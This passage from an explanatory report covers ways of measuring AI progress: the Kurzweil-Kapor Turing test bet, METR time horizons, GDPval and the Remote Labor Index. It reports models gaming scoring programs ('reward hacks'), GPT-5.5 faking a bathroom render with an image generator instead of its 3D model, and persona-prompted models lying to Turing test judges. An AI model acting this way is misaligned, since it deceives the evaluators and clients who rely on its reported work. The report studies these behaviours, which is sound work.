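Kurzweil based his confidence about the date on what he calls the law of accelerating returns. He claimed that the power of information technology doubles every year and the rate of fundamental change every decade, so the next thirty years would bring 140 years' worth of progress at the 2002 rate. He seems to have counted ten years at twice that rate, ten at four times and ten at eight times, which makes 20 + 40 + 80 = 140. If the rate rises smoothly from its 2002 level, the total is about 100. He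 also expected technology "billions of times more powerful" than that of 2002, but 28 annual doublings give a factor of about 270 million. Neither correction matters much to the bet, because the harder step is from computing power to conversation, and we can't work out from doubling times how much power a convincing conversation needs.

Language models have since weakened Kapor's argument about tacit knowledge. They learnt mostly from text, yet questions about human experience were among the least effective at exposing them in San Diego. His argument holds up better for specialised experience, as the rock climbers found when ChatGPT couldn't talk convincingly about fear. Kapor also specified a smart judge who was determined to expose the machine, whereas most San Diego judges made small talk.

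Kurzweil's prediction has held up better than Kapor's, but language models weren't developed the way he described. Nobody built them by reverse-engineering the brain, and the models that passed in San Diego had no bodies. The method that worked was closer to the one Kapor had mocked, feeding a machine an enormous amount of text. Kurzweil was right that more computing power would help, but both men seem to have overestimated how much a machine would need to experience before it could hold a short conversation.

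Kurzweil also argued that an AI would need to surpass human intelligence to pass a valid test, because it has no human past and must defend a fictional one, which is harder than telling the truth. This seems too strong, since con artists keep up false histories for much longer than two hours without superhuman intelligence. A machine that passed would have shown great skill at deception, and it would still have had to hide any superhuman ability that might give it away.

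### No qualifying test so far

The bet is still open, and there is no public record of a qualifying session. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) reports that after Goostman's supposed pass in 2014, Kurzweil didn't concede and posted a transcript to show how poor the program was. He expected a long period of dubious claims. In May 2026, La Nación's *Es científico, trabajó en Google y predice que en 2029 los humanos* reported that he still gave 2029 as the date and thought it might be conservative.

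Scale is not the obstacle, because a session of three trials takes less total time than the fifteen-minute experiment in San Diego. The session takes 72 hours of judges' time and 54 hours of human witnesses' time, or 126 hours in all, while the San Diego experiment took 198 hours, with two people in each of 396 games. The organisers would also need far fewer people, but each judge would have to give up a full working day per trial.

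Traders on Manifold's play-money market *AGI When?* have discussed how the wager might end without a test. One thought Kapor or Kurzweil would most likely concede. Another argued that nobody would train an AI to lie as well as the test requires, so Kurzweil should lose under the rules as written. The second argument is weak because the San Diego researchers got ordinary models to lie convincingly with a persona prompt. One of those models, Llama, is free to download, so someone could train it further to lie better.

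### Why two hours is harder than fifteen minutes

If each message in a conversation has a 2% chance of exposing the machine, regardless of what came before, the probability that it remains undetected after n messages is 0.98ⁿ.

| Conversation | Messages | Chance of surviving |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Median five-minute game in San Diego | 8 | 85% |
| Median fifteen-minute game | 22 | 64% |
| Two hours at the fifteen-minute pace | 176 | 3% |

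The counts include the judge's messages. Counting only the machine's replies, with a 4% chance of detection for each, gives almost the same results. A machine with a 3% chance of fooling each judge would fool two out of three in about one trial in 400. To have an even chance of going undetected for two hours with one judge, it would have to cut its risk of detection per message from 2% to about 0.4%.

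The 2% is an illustration, and it is too high for the models and judges in San Diego. If judges guess whenever they haven't caught the machine, it should win half of the 64% of fifteen-minute games in which it goes uncaught, or 32% of all games, but GPT-5 won 59%.

The assumption that messages are independent is also doubtful, partly because judges differ. If half of them ask questions that carry a 4% risk per message and the other half ask questions that carry none, the average risk is still 2%. But the machine survives two hours half the time instead of 3% of the time, because almost all the judges in the first group catch it and none in the second do. Kapor's chances therefore depend heavily on which judges the committee picks.

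In other ways the risk per message probably grows. A judge can compare each new answer with all the earlier ones, so each addition to an invented life story has more chances to contradict something already said. Eleven replies form 55 pairs that might conflict, while 88 replies form 3,828. An honest human witness has much less trouble staying consistent, because real memories mostly agree with one another.

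The evidence on length is mixed. In the fifteen-minute games, judges who exchanged more messages were no more accurate, which is hard to reconcile with a constant risk of detection per message. But all those games lasted the same time, so the number of messages partly measured how fast people typed. The experiment could also easily have missed an effect. If the risk were 2% per message, doubling a conversation from 15 messages to 30 would cut the machine's win rate from about 37% to 27%. With around 150 games per model, chance could hide a gap of that size more often than not.

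In the five-minute games of *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, judges did better in longer games against Llama but worse in longer games against ELIZA, probably because those who saw through ELIZA ended the game early. In *A Rigorous Turing Test*, an early report of the Canterbury experiment, Temtsin (2025) suggested that short time limits might explain why language models had passed other tests. *Human or Machine?* (2026), a study of AI systems that converse aloud, found no significant trend in judges' accuracy as dialogues got longer. This is weak evidence about text, since a synthetic voice may reveal the machine in its first sentence. Judges took even the best conversational system for a human only 31% of the time in English, compared with 87% for real speakers.

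Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria (2025), in *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever*, put the same off-the-shelf models through an easier and a harder test. In the easier one, a person chatted with a single witness for two minutes. In the harder one, a judge compared a human and an AI for five minutes, and both the judge and the human witness earned a 50-cent bonus, doubling their pay, if the judge was right. They report that a model could pass the easier test but failed the harder one. The extra three minutes may have helped the judges, but so may the side-by-side comparison and the bonus. No published experiment has extended the conversation to two hours while keeping everything else fixed, so nobody knows how much worse today's models would do at that length.

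### Barnett's expert judges

The bet leaves the choice of judges to its committee. Matthew Barnett, who writes forecasting questions about AI, specified them more tightly in Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022). His three adjectives have set meanings:

- "Long" means that the AI communicates with the judges for at least two consecutive hours.
- "Informed" means that all the judges and human witnesses have an expert understanding of current AI and of how it fails.
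- "Adversarial" means that the judges do their best to unmask the AI and the human witnesses do their best to prove that they are human.

An expert witness makes a large difference. The students in San Diego got no training in how to prove they were human. Barnett's witnesses know which tasks current models do badly and can demonstrate them without waiting for the judge to ask, and the judge knows which answers to distrust.

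The pass mark is surprisingly low, though. At least half the judges must rate the AI as more human than at least 20% of the human witnesses, which is one witness out of five. A judge who couldn't tell the six apart would name the AI as the impostor one time in six, but the AI can pass even if half the judges name it, three times the rate expected from guessing. A machine could therefore pass Barnett's test while experts could still clearly detect it. The bet's ranking rule is stricter because the computer must match two humans out of three.

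In February 2025 the Metaculus forecast for Barnett's test was 4 December 2028. By October it had moved five months later, to 10 May 2029, with the middle half of the range running from November 2026 to October 2033. Between those two forecasts, Jones and Bergen announced GPT-4.5's 73% win rate in a five-minute game. Only about 175 people had made forecasts, so a few changes of mind could account for the shift, but forecasters evidently didn't take the five-minute result as a sign that the long test was near.

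Forecasts for the bet vary more. In late October 2025, the 525 forecasters on the question posed by Barnett (2020), in *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, gave Kurzweil's side an 85% chance. Manifold's *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?* stood at 60% in July 2025. A related market, listed on Manifold's *Which AI model will first pass the Longbets version of the Turing test?*, stood at 52% in November for a pass by the end of 2029. These figures are about a year old and predate the models of 2026. Some of the gap may come from practical doubts, since even if a machine could pass, Kurzweil can't win unless someone organises a session or Kapor concedes.

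The date an AI passes the test may also be a poor guide to when AI starts to matter. A reader raised this objection to *Update to Samotsvety AGI timelines*, a post by forecasters who had defined human-level AI by an adversarial Turing test. Judges might still find ways to identify an AI long after it had transformed the economy. Conversely, an AI that passed might have little economic effect if regulators restricted it or if it cost more than human workers.

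### From two hours to a hundred

Some people argue that an AI that survives several hours of hard questioning by an expert would plausibly do well even at work that takes a person years, because the expert would have found any serious weakness. In an online discussion of this idea, one commenter disagreed. He thought it plausible that an AI could soon pass a two-hour test and still be a "paradigm-shift" away from passing a 100-hour one, or from human-level intelligence in the sense that matters.

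The exposure model is one reason to take him seriously. A machine with an even chance of surviving two hours would have to do so fifty times in a row to survive a hundred hours. Its chance would be 0.5⁵⁰, or about 1 in 10¹⁵. To restore an even chance, its developers would have to cut the risk per message to about a fiftieth of its original level.

A longer test also allows different kinds of questions. In a hundred hours, or two and a half working weeks, a judge can teach the witnesses an unfamiliar board game or the basics of an invented language, set exercises, and come back days later to see whether they have improved. A person learns from the mistakes of the first week. In two hours, a judge can find out what a witness already knows and how well it reasons, but has little time to see whether it can learn a job.

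## METR's measure of how long a task AI can complete

METR, a research organisation in Berkeley, California, estimates how long a task each AI model can complete. It gives the models computing tasks that it has also given to skilled people, and measures a task's length by how long a person takes. A model with a two-hour "time horizon" has about a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person two hours. When it succeeds, it is usually several times faster than the person.

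### Timing people and running models

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure using 170 tasks. Sixty-six are single steps that take a person between 1 and 30 seconds, such as picking out the shell script from four file names. Another 97 take between a minute and 30 hours, such as fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation (about 9 minutes) or writing a program to convert data from one format to another (56 minutes). The remaining seven are eight-hour problems in machine-learning research.

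The human testers were professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average. They made over 800 attempts, totalling 2,529 hours. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts, which gives less weight to one very slow attempt than an ordinary average does. If two people take one hour and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours. The researchers used estimates for 21 tasks that had no human times.

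Each model then tried each task about eight times, using software that let it run commands and see the results. A program scored every attempt as a success or a failure. On tasks with a continuous score, such as making a program run faster, the researchers set the pass mark at human performance. A superhuman solution therefore counts the same as one that barely reaches the human standard, whereas in Turing's game being better than a person might count against a model.

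### Reading the horizon from a curve

Models succeed less often on longer tasks. Kwa and colleagues fitted a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from near 100% to near 0%, to each model's results:

p = σ(β(ln h − ln t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, h is the 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The formula is easier to use as odds: p/(1 − p) = (h/t)^β. When t equals h, the odds are 1, so the chance of success is 50%.

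On the original suite, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 289 minutes. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* puts its 80% horizon at 27 minutes. These two numbers determine its curve. An 80% chance of success means odds of 4, so (289/27)^β = 4, and β = ln 4 / ln 10.7 ≈ 0.585. For an eight-hour (480-minute) task, the odds are (289/480)^0.585 ≈ 0.74, so the chance of success is 0.74/1.74, or about 43%.

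| Time the task takes a person | Opus 4.5's predicted success |
| --- | --- |
| 1 minute | 96% |
| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 71% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 43% |
| 40 hours | 22% |

Each doubling of a task's length cuts the odds of success by a third, so the success rate doesn't drop sharply at the 50% horizon. This is one reason *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a statistical reanalysis of METR's data, treats the whole curve of success rate against task length as a more complete summary than the 50% point.

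Opus 4.5's curve is unusually flat. Its 80% horizon of 27 minutes is almost eleven times shorter than its 50% horizon, while the 80% horizons in the 2025 paper were four to six times shorter. The Decoder noted that 27 minutes was about the same as for older models, so most of the improvement was on longer tasks. But METR's 95% interval for the 50% horizon ran from 110 to 1,268 minutes, so some of the flatness may be noise.

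The predictions for long tasks also depend on the type of curve. Toby Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) explored a simpler rule, in which a model has the same chance of failing in every minute of human working time. (The calculation of a machine's chances in a two-hour Turing test also used constant risk.) With a half-life of 289 minutes, Opus 4.5 would complete 32% of eight-hour tasks but only 0.3% of forty-hour tasks, whereas the logistic curve predicts 22% for forty-hour tasks. Constant risk also implies an 80% horizon of 93 minutes, far above the 27 minutes from METR's fit, so it describes this model poorly on shorter tasks. Only results from week-long tasks could show which curve is more accurate for long tasks.

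### From two seconds to a working week

In *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR (2026) enlarged the suite to 228 tasks and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. The table combines those estimates with earlier and later ones.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds | |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
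| o3 | April 2025 | 121 minutes | 74 to 201 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |

In March 2026 METR (2026) corrected a curve-fitting error that had inflated horizons more for recent models than for earlier ones. The correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, so the January figures for models such as Opus 4.5 are somewhat too high.

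METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its graph in May, at 16 hours or more. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) was METR's next major update, published in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update included tasks far longer than the old ones, and the exponential growth continued. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. That is the latest value, but it is second-hand and much less precise than those in the table.

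Estimates of how fast horizons grow depend on which models and tasks they include.

| Source | Models | Doubling time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kwa and colleagues | 2019 to early 2025 | 207 days |
| METR, January 2026 | 2019 to 2025 | 196 days |
| METR, January 2026 | 2023 to 2025 | 131 days |
| METR, January 2026 | 2024 to 2025 | 89 days |
| The Information, as cited by Faisal | Recent models | 3.6 months |

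The differences matter for forecasts because horizons that double every 207 days grow about 3.4-fold in a year, while those that double every 89 days grow 17-fold. Extrapolating their trend, Kwa and colleagues projected that horizons would reach one working month, or 167 hours, between mid-2028 and mid-2031.

METR had more confidence in the trend than in any one model's horizon, because it expected an unusually easy set of tasks to raise every model's score together. But on the new suite, the horizons of two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. This shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131, even though many of the tasks were the same. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty.

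### Too few long tasks

To estimate a model's horizon, METR needs tasks that the model usually completes and tasks that it usually fails. By early 2026 it was running out of tasks that the best models usually failed. In its February progress report, METR (2026) called even the enlarged suite "nearly saturated", meaning that the best models succeeded so often that METR could hardly tell them apart. The suite had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14, but METR had measured human times for only five of them and estimated the rest. If those estimates are double the true times, a horizon that depends mostly on them will also be about double its true length.

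The shortage explains why the interval for Opus 4.6 is so wide. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) quotes David Rein of METR as saying of such estimates, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." The 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 was twice that for OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released two months earlier, but Lee pointed out that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration was real. When METR added Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that suite.

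Cheating adds another uncertainty. A model can sometimes get a passing score without doing the task, for instance by exploiting an error in the scoring program. METR searches the runs for these "reward hacks", and reviewers decide how to score them. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at tasks of a certain length, solves four honestly, cheats in three and fails three. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 57% if METR drops those attempts, and 70% if they count as successes. If the curve were as flat as Opus 4.5's and the odds of success changed by the same factor at every task length, dropping the cheating attempts would make the horizon 3.3 times as long as counting them as failures, and counting them as successes would make it 8.5 times as long. In June 2026 METR had three different horizon values for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how it counted cheating.

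### Marcus's objection to the 50% bar

After the Mythos Preview result, Marcus argued in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that 50% is a low and arbitrary bar. He considers reliability the main problem with generative AI, and a graph of tasks that models complete half the time doesn't address it. He added that the suite still had plenty of room to measure progress at 80% success and even more at 95%.

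The worked example partly supports his objection. If Opus 4.5's curve held for very short tasks, its 95% horizon would be about two minutes and its 99% horizon about seven seconds. An employer who can't check the work will care much more about these numbers than about the 50% horizon of 289 minutes. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could change the result.

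The choice of success rate matters less for forecasting. In the 2025 paper, 80% horizons doubled every 204 days and 50% horizons every 207. If both keep growing at about the same rate, a later model's 80% horizon will match the 50% horizon of a model today. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives Mythos Preview's 80% horizon as 4 hours, about the same as the 50% horizon in late 2025.

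A 50% success rate may also be good enough if someone can easily recognise a right answer. If each attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, at least one of five would succeed 97% of the time. Real models gain less from repetition. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks near its horizon, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeds half the time on the mixed tasks, five attempts raise its overall success rate from 50% to only 66%, because repeating a task it always fails doesn't help.

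Skilled professionals also failed many of the longer tasks that Kwa and colleagues used, succeeding in only 286 of 558 attempts (51%). That rate doesn't give a human time horizon, because the tasks varied greatly in length and some testers may have given up.

Marcus also objected that the graph covers only software and is not evidence about general intelligence. METR agrees that a two-hour horizon doesn't mean an AI can do everything a person can do in two hours. It found similar growth in other fields, but with horizons of different lengths, and expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to vary by several orders of magnitude.

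### Clean tasks and messy work

METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and a program that can check the result. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that the tasks are so unrealistic, and the human sample so small and biased, that the graph is almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. He draws partly on METR's own list of ways the tasks differ from real work. For example, no task involves cooperating or competing with anyone else, few require careful use of a limited resource, and mistakes have severe consequences in very few.

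Kwa and colleagues tested part of this objection by scoring the longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as novelty or an environment that changes while the model is working. Models did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones of the same length, but they improved at a similar rate on both. This is good evidence against Witkin's strongest claim, but weaker evidence about ordinary jobs, because even the messier tasks had to be simple enough for a program to score.

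An AI's measured time horizon depends heavily on which people METR times. On a small set of METR's own software issues, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code. The models succeeded as often as the contractors' times would predict, but less often than the staff's times would predict. METR therefore compares its tasks to the work of a new employee or a freelancer. An AI with an eight-hour horizon can't necessarily do what an experienced employee does in a day.

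Companies have begun to publish results from real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated how many research tasks its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, completed in March and October. Their completion rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that would take four to eight. Fitting a logistic curve to each month's two figures gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October, a doubling every five months.

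Two hours is far less than the working week reported for GPT-6 Astra. Much of the gap may exist because OpenAI's researchers know their own projects, so a task that would take a contractor 40 hours might take them two to eight. The agents' mix of models and tasks also differs from METR's.

The 80% horizons on the same two curves hardly changed, from about 13 minutes in March to 16 in October. These figures are rough, because each curve is based on only two points and 80% lies well outside their range. But Naam also got 16 minutes from OpenAI's more detailed data, adjusted for faulty tasks and tools. He found about nine minutes at Google. The 80% horizons he extrapolated from the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks, were 33 times longer than the OpenAI figure and 41 times longer than the Google figure. Marcus's complaint about reliability therefore looks stronger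 on real work than on METR's suite, where 50% and 80% horizons had grown together.

Much of the recent progress may also be specific to tasks that a program can check. Developers train models by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts and works best when success is easy to verify. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that the acceleration it measured was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. METR's November update added tasks that depend on judgment. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch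 AI sets for employees.

METR has also tried a measure without a pass mark, the "expenditure horizon", which is the budget at which an AI and a person achieve the same improvement. The AI is better value below that budget, and the person is better value above it. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a trial on a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. People spent roughly $2,500 on each 1% gain in speed. Six AI models, each allowed up to $10,000 per run, had expenditure horizons between $0 and $3,300, and the best two gained about 1% and 1.5%. METR considers the $2,500 figure very uncertain, and this was only one contest, but the measure can show how far an AI falls short of people or exceeds them.

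### Conversation and work compared

In Jones and Bergen's fifteen-minute Turing tests, GPT-5 won 59% of its games and Llama-3.1-405B, a model about a year older, won 56%. The difference is three or four percentage points, with a 95% margin of error of about 11 points, so the results are not good evidence that either model was more convincing.

METR's January table gives GPT-5 a horizon of 214 minutes but has no value for Llama. The nearest substitute is GPT-4o, which OpenAI released two months before Llama and which has a horizon of about 5 minutes on the new suite. If Llama's software ability is similar to GPT-4o's, GPT-5 can complete tasks more than forty times as long as Llama can, a difference of over five doublings. GPT-5's horizon is still more than ten times GPT-4o's if we take the low end of METR's interval for GPT-5 and the high end for GPT-4o.

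GPT-4o's own results avoid the need for a substitute, though they come from different versions of the Turing test.

| Model and prompt | Turing test result | METR's 50% horizon |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 with persona | Won 59% of three-party games | 214 minutes |
| GPT-4o with persona | Called human in 77% of two-party games | About 5 minutes |
| GPT-4o without persona | Won 21% of three-party games | About 5 minutes |

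The 77% comes from two-party games, so it doesn't mean that GPT-4o was more convincing than GPT-5. But a model could evidently seem human to most judges in a short chat even though it could complete only about half of the software tasks that take a person five minutes. GPT-4.5 gives a cleaner comparison, because the persona doubled its win rate without making it more capable.

Following a conversation takes some of the same abilities as following instructions, so this comparison doesn't show that conversation and work are unrelated. ELIZA, for example, can't do any of METR's longer tasks and won only 17% of its fifteen-minute games. Once judges are guessing, however, further ability has little effect on a model's win rate. The relationship might be stronger with expert judges, or in games long enough for a judge to set a programming exercise.

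The comparison also doesn't show that GPT-5 is forty times better than GPT-4o at anything except METR's tasks, and METR may have used different settings and software from those in the Turing tests. GPT-5's horizon is little help in predicting whether the model could win Kurzweil and Kapor's bet, even though the horizon is longer than the bet's two hours, because a programmer may spend two hours finding one bug without speaking to anyone, while the computer in the bet has to sustain an invented life story under questioning.

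## GDPval and the Remote Labor Index: tests made of paid work

METR's tasks come from software and other technical computing work, so a long time horizon is little evidence that a model can design a ring or write a sales quote. To cover more of the economy, researchers have built tests from paid work. The best known are OpenAI's GDPval and the Remote Labor Index. In autumn 2025, GPT-5 scored 39% on GDPval but 1.7% on the Remote Labor Index.

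### Judging AI by jobs and money

The idea of judging AI by the jobs it can do is older than large language models. In 2005 the Stanford computer scientist Nils Nilsson proposed replacing the Turing test with an "employment test". A program passes for a job if it can do it acceptably, and the test measures progress towards human-level AI by the share of paid jobs that programs can do. Nilsson wanted general systems that could learn jobs as people do, rather than a separate program for every job. In *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science*, Nilsson (2008) quoted Turing's remark that we don't need an infinity of machines for different jobs, because one universal machine will do.

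Nilsson's employment test removes the penalty for superhuman ability, since employers wouldn't object to a bookkeeper who adds faster than any human. It is also very strict. Suppose every job consists of ten tasks, and an AI can do nine of them in each job. It would score 90% on a test of separate tasks but zero on Nilsson's test, because it couldn't do any job completely.

In 2023 Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, suggested giving an AI $100,000 and asking it to make $1 million by selling things online. The AI would have to find a product, deal with manufacturers and attract customers. Money is an objective score, but one success would be weak evidence of skill because it could be luck. A gambler who stakes $100,000 on fair bets has a 10% chance of reaching $1 million before going broke, because fair bets leave the average outcome unchanged. If ten AIs each spent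 everything on one risky product with the same odds, the chance that at least one would pass is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. An AI that failed could still be competent, since most competent shopkeepers can't multiply their money tenfold either.

### How GDPval picks its tasks

OpenAI released GDPval in September 2025. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers 44 occupations with high total pay and mostly digital work. They come from the nine sectors, including manufacturing, finance and health care, that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product. People in those occupations together earn about $3 trillion a year.

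GDPval counted an occupation as mostly digital if at least 60% of its tasks were digital, weighted by measures such as importance and frequency. GPT-4o classified the tasks. Registered nurses and supervisors of police officers met this threshold, although much of their work can't be done on a computer. An AI could therefore complete every nursing task in GDPval without being able to look after a patient.

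Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, based on their own work. Each task has a request, often with reference files, and a professional's finished work. Other experts reviewed each task about five times. The tasks take a professional about seven hours on average, though half of the 1,320 take four hours or less. OpenAI published 220 of the tasks and based the launch scores on those.

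### A sales quote and its graders

*What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), a report from Epoch AI, describes a GDPval task in which an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer has to send a quote to a prospective client. The model gets the request and a spreadsheet of prices. It has to find the relevant World Health Organization standards on the web and produce the quote as a spreadsheet.

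At launch, each model did every task three times, and three graders compared each attempt with the professional's work. For the sales quote, a grader who knows the occupation opens the request, the price list and the unlabelled quotes, then ranks the quotes and explains the ranking. A comparison took more than an hour on average. If the model's quotes win four of the nine comparisons, tie two and lose three, its win rate on the task is 44% and its win-or-tie rate is 67%.

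The usual headline figure, the win-or-tie rate, can make a model look closer to the experts than it is. If two equally good professionals tied in 20% of comparisons, each would win 40%, for a win-or-tie rate of 60%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest rate when GDPval launched, 47.6%, so it lost more comparisons than it won.

By February 2026 the best score was 74%, from OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro. Brand and Burnham break this down into 60% wins and 14% ties, so graders preferred the model's work more than twice as often as the expert's. The score predates GPT-6 Astra and other models of late 2026, and probably understates what AI can do now. Brand and Burnham already considered GDPval the closest to saturated of the three benchmarks they compared.

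GDPval keeps Turing's blind comparison of a human and a machine, but the grader judges which work is better instead of which is human. A model therefore gains nothing by imitating human mistakes or slowness, and it can score higher than the person it competes with. The blinding was imperfect because OpenAI's models often used long dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and xAI's Grok sometimes referred to itself by name. Such a clue would reveal which one was the machine in a Turing test, but in GDPval it matters only if the grader is prejudiced for or against AI.

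GPT-4o, when given a persona, had convinced most judges in a two-party Turing test that it was human, but it scored only 12.5% on GDPval.

Style still has some influence. GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting, and more than half of its PDF files contained stray black squares. Patwardhan and colleagues prompted it to convert its work to images and check for faults before submitting, which removed the squares and raised its win rate by about five percentage points. These instructions fixed something a customer would care about, unlike the persona prompts in San Diego.

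Expert graders agreed only 71% of the time. When other experts reviewed comparisons GPT-5 had lost, they preferred its work in 23% of their ratings. An individual verdict is therefore unreliable. Averaging about 2,000 comparisons per model removes most of the random error, but it can't remove a bias that graders share, such as a preference for attractive slides.

### Complete projects from freelancers

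In October 2025 the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and Scale AI, which supplies AI training data, released the *Remote Labor Index* (RLI; Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025). The researchers bought samples of finished work, mostly from freelancers on the online marketplace Upwork, instead of asking experts to write tasks. The 240 projects include product animations, architectural drawings, music, browser games and data dashboards. Each has a client's brief, the files needed to do the work, and what the professional delivered.

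According to the freelancers, the projects took 28.9 hours and cost $633 on average. The medians were lower, at 11.5 hours and $200, because a few very large projects pull the averages up.

In one project, a client wants a new version of an engagement ring, with a marquise-cut stone instead of the emerald-cut one. The AI gets a reference photograph and a table of specifications, and has to deliver a 3D model and realistic images of the ring in rose and yellow gold.

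An evaluator reads the brief, examines the professional's ring, then opens the AI's files and judges them as a reasonable client would. The evaluator gives one of three ratings:

1. The AI's work doesn't satisfy the brief as well as the professional's, or is so much worse that a reasonable client would reject it.
2. It satisfies the brief as well as the professional's, and the client would accept it.
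3. The client would accept it, and its overall quality is better than the professional's.

Three evaluators rate each piece of work, and the majority decides. The automation rate is the share of projects that get a 2 or a 3. If the professional's work has minor flaws, evaluators forgive similar flaws in the AI's work.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 made a much better ring than earlier models did, but the prongs holding the stone were crude on close inspection. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* concludes that a client would not accept the ring as finished work, so it adds no more to the automation rate than a corrupt file would. To record partial progress, the researchers also compare different AIs' work and calculate a relative score, with the human professionals fixed at 1,000. When the index launched, the best AI scored 509.

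### From six projects to thirty-eight

That AI, an agent called Manus, completed six of the 240 projects, or 2.5%. GPT-5 completed four. Manus's successes were worth $1,720 out of a possible $143,991, or 1.2%, so they paid less than the average project. Evaluators found poor quality in 46% of the AI work and missing parts in 36%. Some videos lasted eight seconds when the client had asked for eight minutes.

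Mazeika and colleagues report that evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, but evaluators will nearly always agree when nearly all the work fails. Two people who each passed 3% of the work at random would agree in 0.97² + 0.03² = 94% of cases. The researchers' own checks are more convincing. They re-examined every pass and found no wrongly failed work in a random sample of 50 other comparisons. A sample of 50 still can't rule out a wrongful failure rate of up to 5.8%, more than twice the 2.5% that Manus scored.

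The best completion rate has since risen about sixfold. In July 2026 The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gave a rate of 16.1% for Anthropic's Fable 5, and the Center for AI Safety now puts it at 15.8%, or 38 projects. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 completed 8.3%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed 6.3%. The 95% interval is about 12% to 21% for Fable 5 and about 1% to 5% for Manus at launch, so chance is very unlikely to explain the rise.

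Better test conditions explain some of the improvement. At launch, the average attempt used $2.34 of computing, and many models had only an hour. Newer models had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs, and a second AI agent that criticised the first one's work until it improved. Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 per project, while the others had $50. But the launch conditions can't have been the only obstacle. Brand and Burnham report that Claude Opus 4.5 scored only 4% even after the researchers had provided more software and much more time.

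These results also predate GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI claims in *GPT‑6 Astra* that the model is the world's best at using a computer. If that is true, Astra may well score higher than Fable 5, because AI agents often fail RLI projects by handling professional software badly.

### A fake bathroom

Another RLI project asks for a redesigned apartment, including realistic images of the bathroom based on a 3D model. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive image, but it had made the image with a picture generator instead of from its 3D model, which was misshapen and had no surface detail. Like Goostman's guinea pig, the image was meant to create an impression that the rest of the work didn't support.

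An evaluator has to open the 3D file to notice this. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge to replace the evaluators and adjusted its strictness until its verdicts on older models matched theirs. On newer models, the judge passed far more projects than human evaluators did, 17.9% compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.5 and 18.8% compared with 8.3% for Opus 4.8. The Center attributes this to the judge being as bad at using professional software as the AIs it grades.

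OpenAI's automated grader for GDPval agreed with human experts 66% of the time, five percentage points less than the experts agreed with one another. It was least reliable when grading OpenAI's own best models, perhaps because models tend to give higher scores to answers like their own. Both tests therefore still depend on human graders, which makes them slow and expensive to repeat for every new model.

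### Why GPT-5 scored 39% and 1.7%

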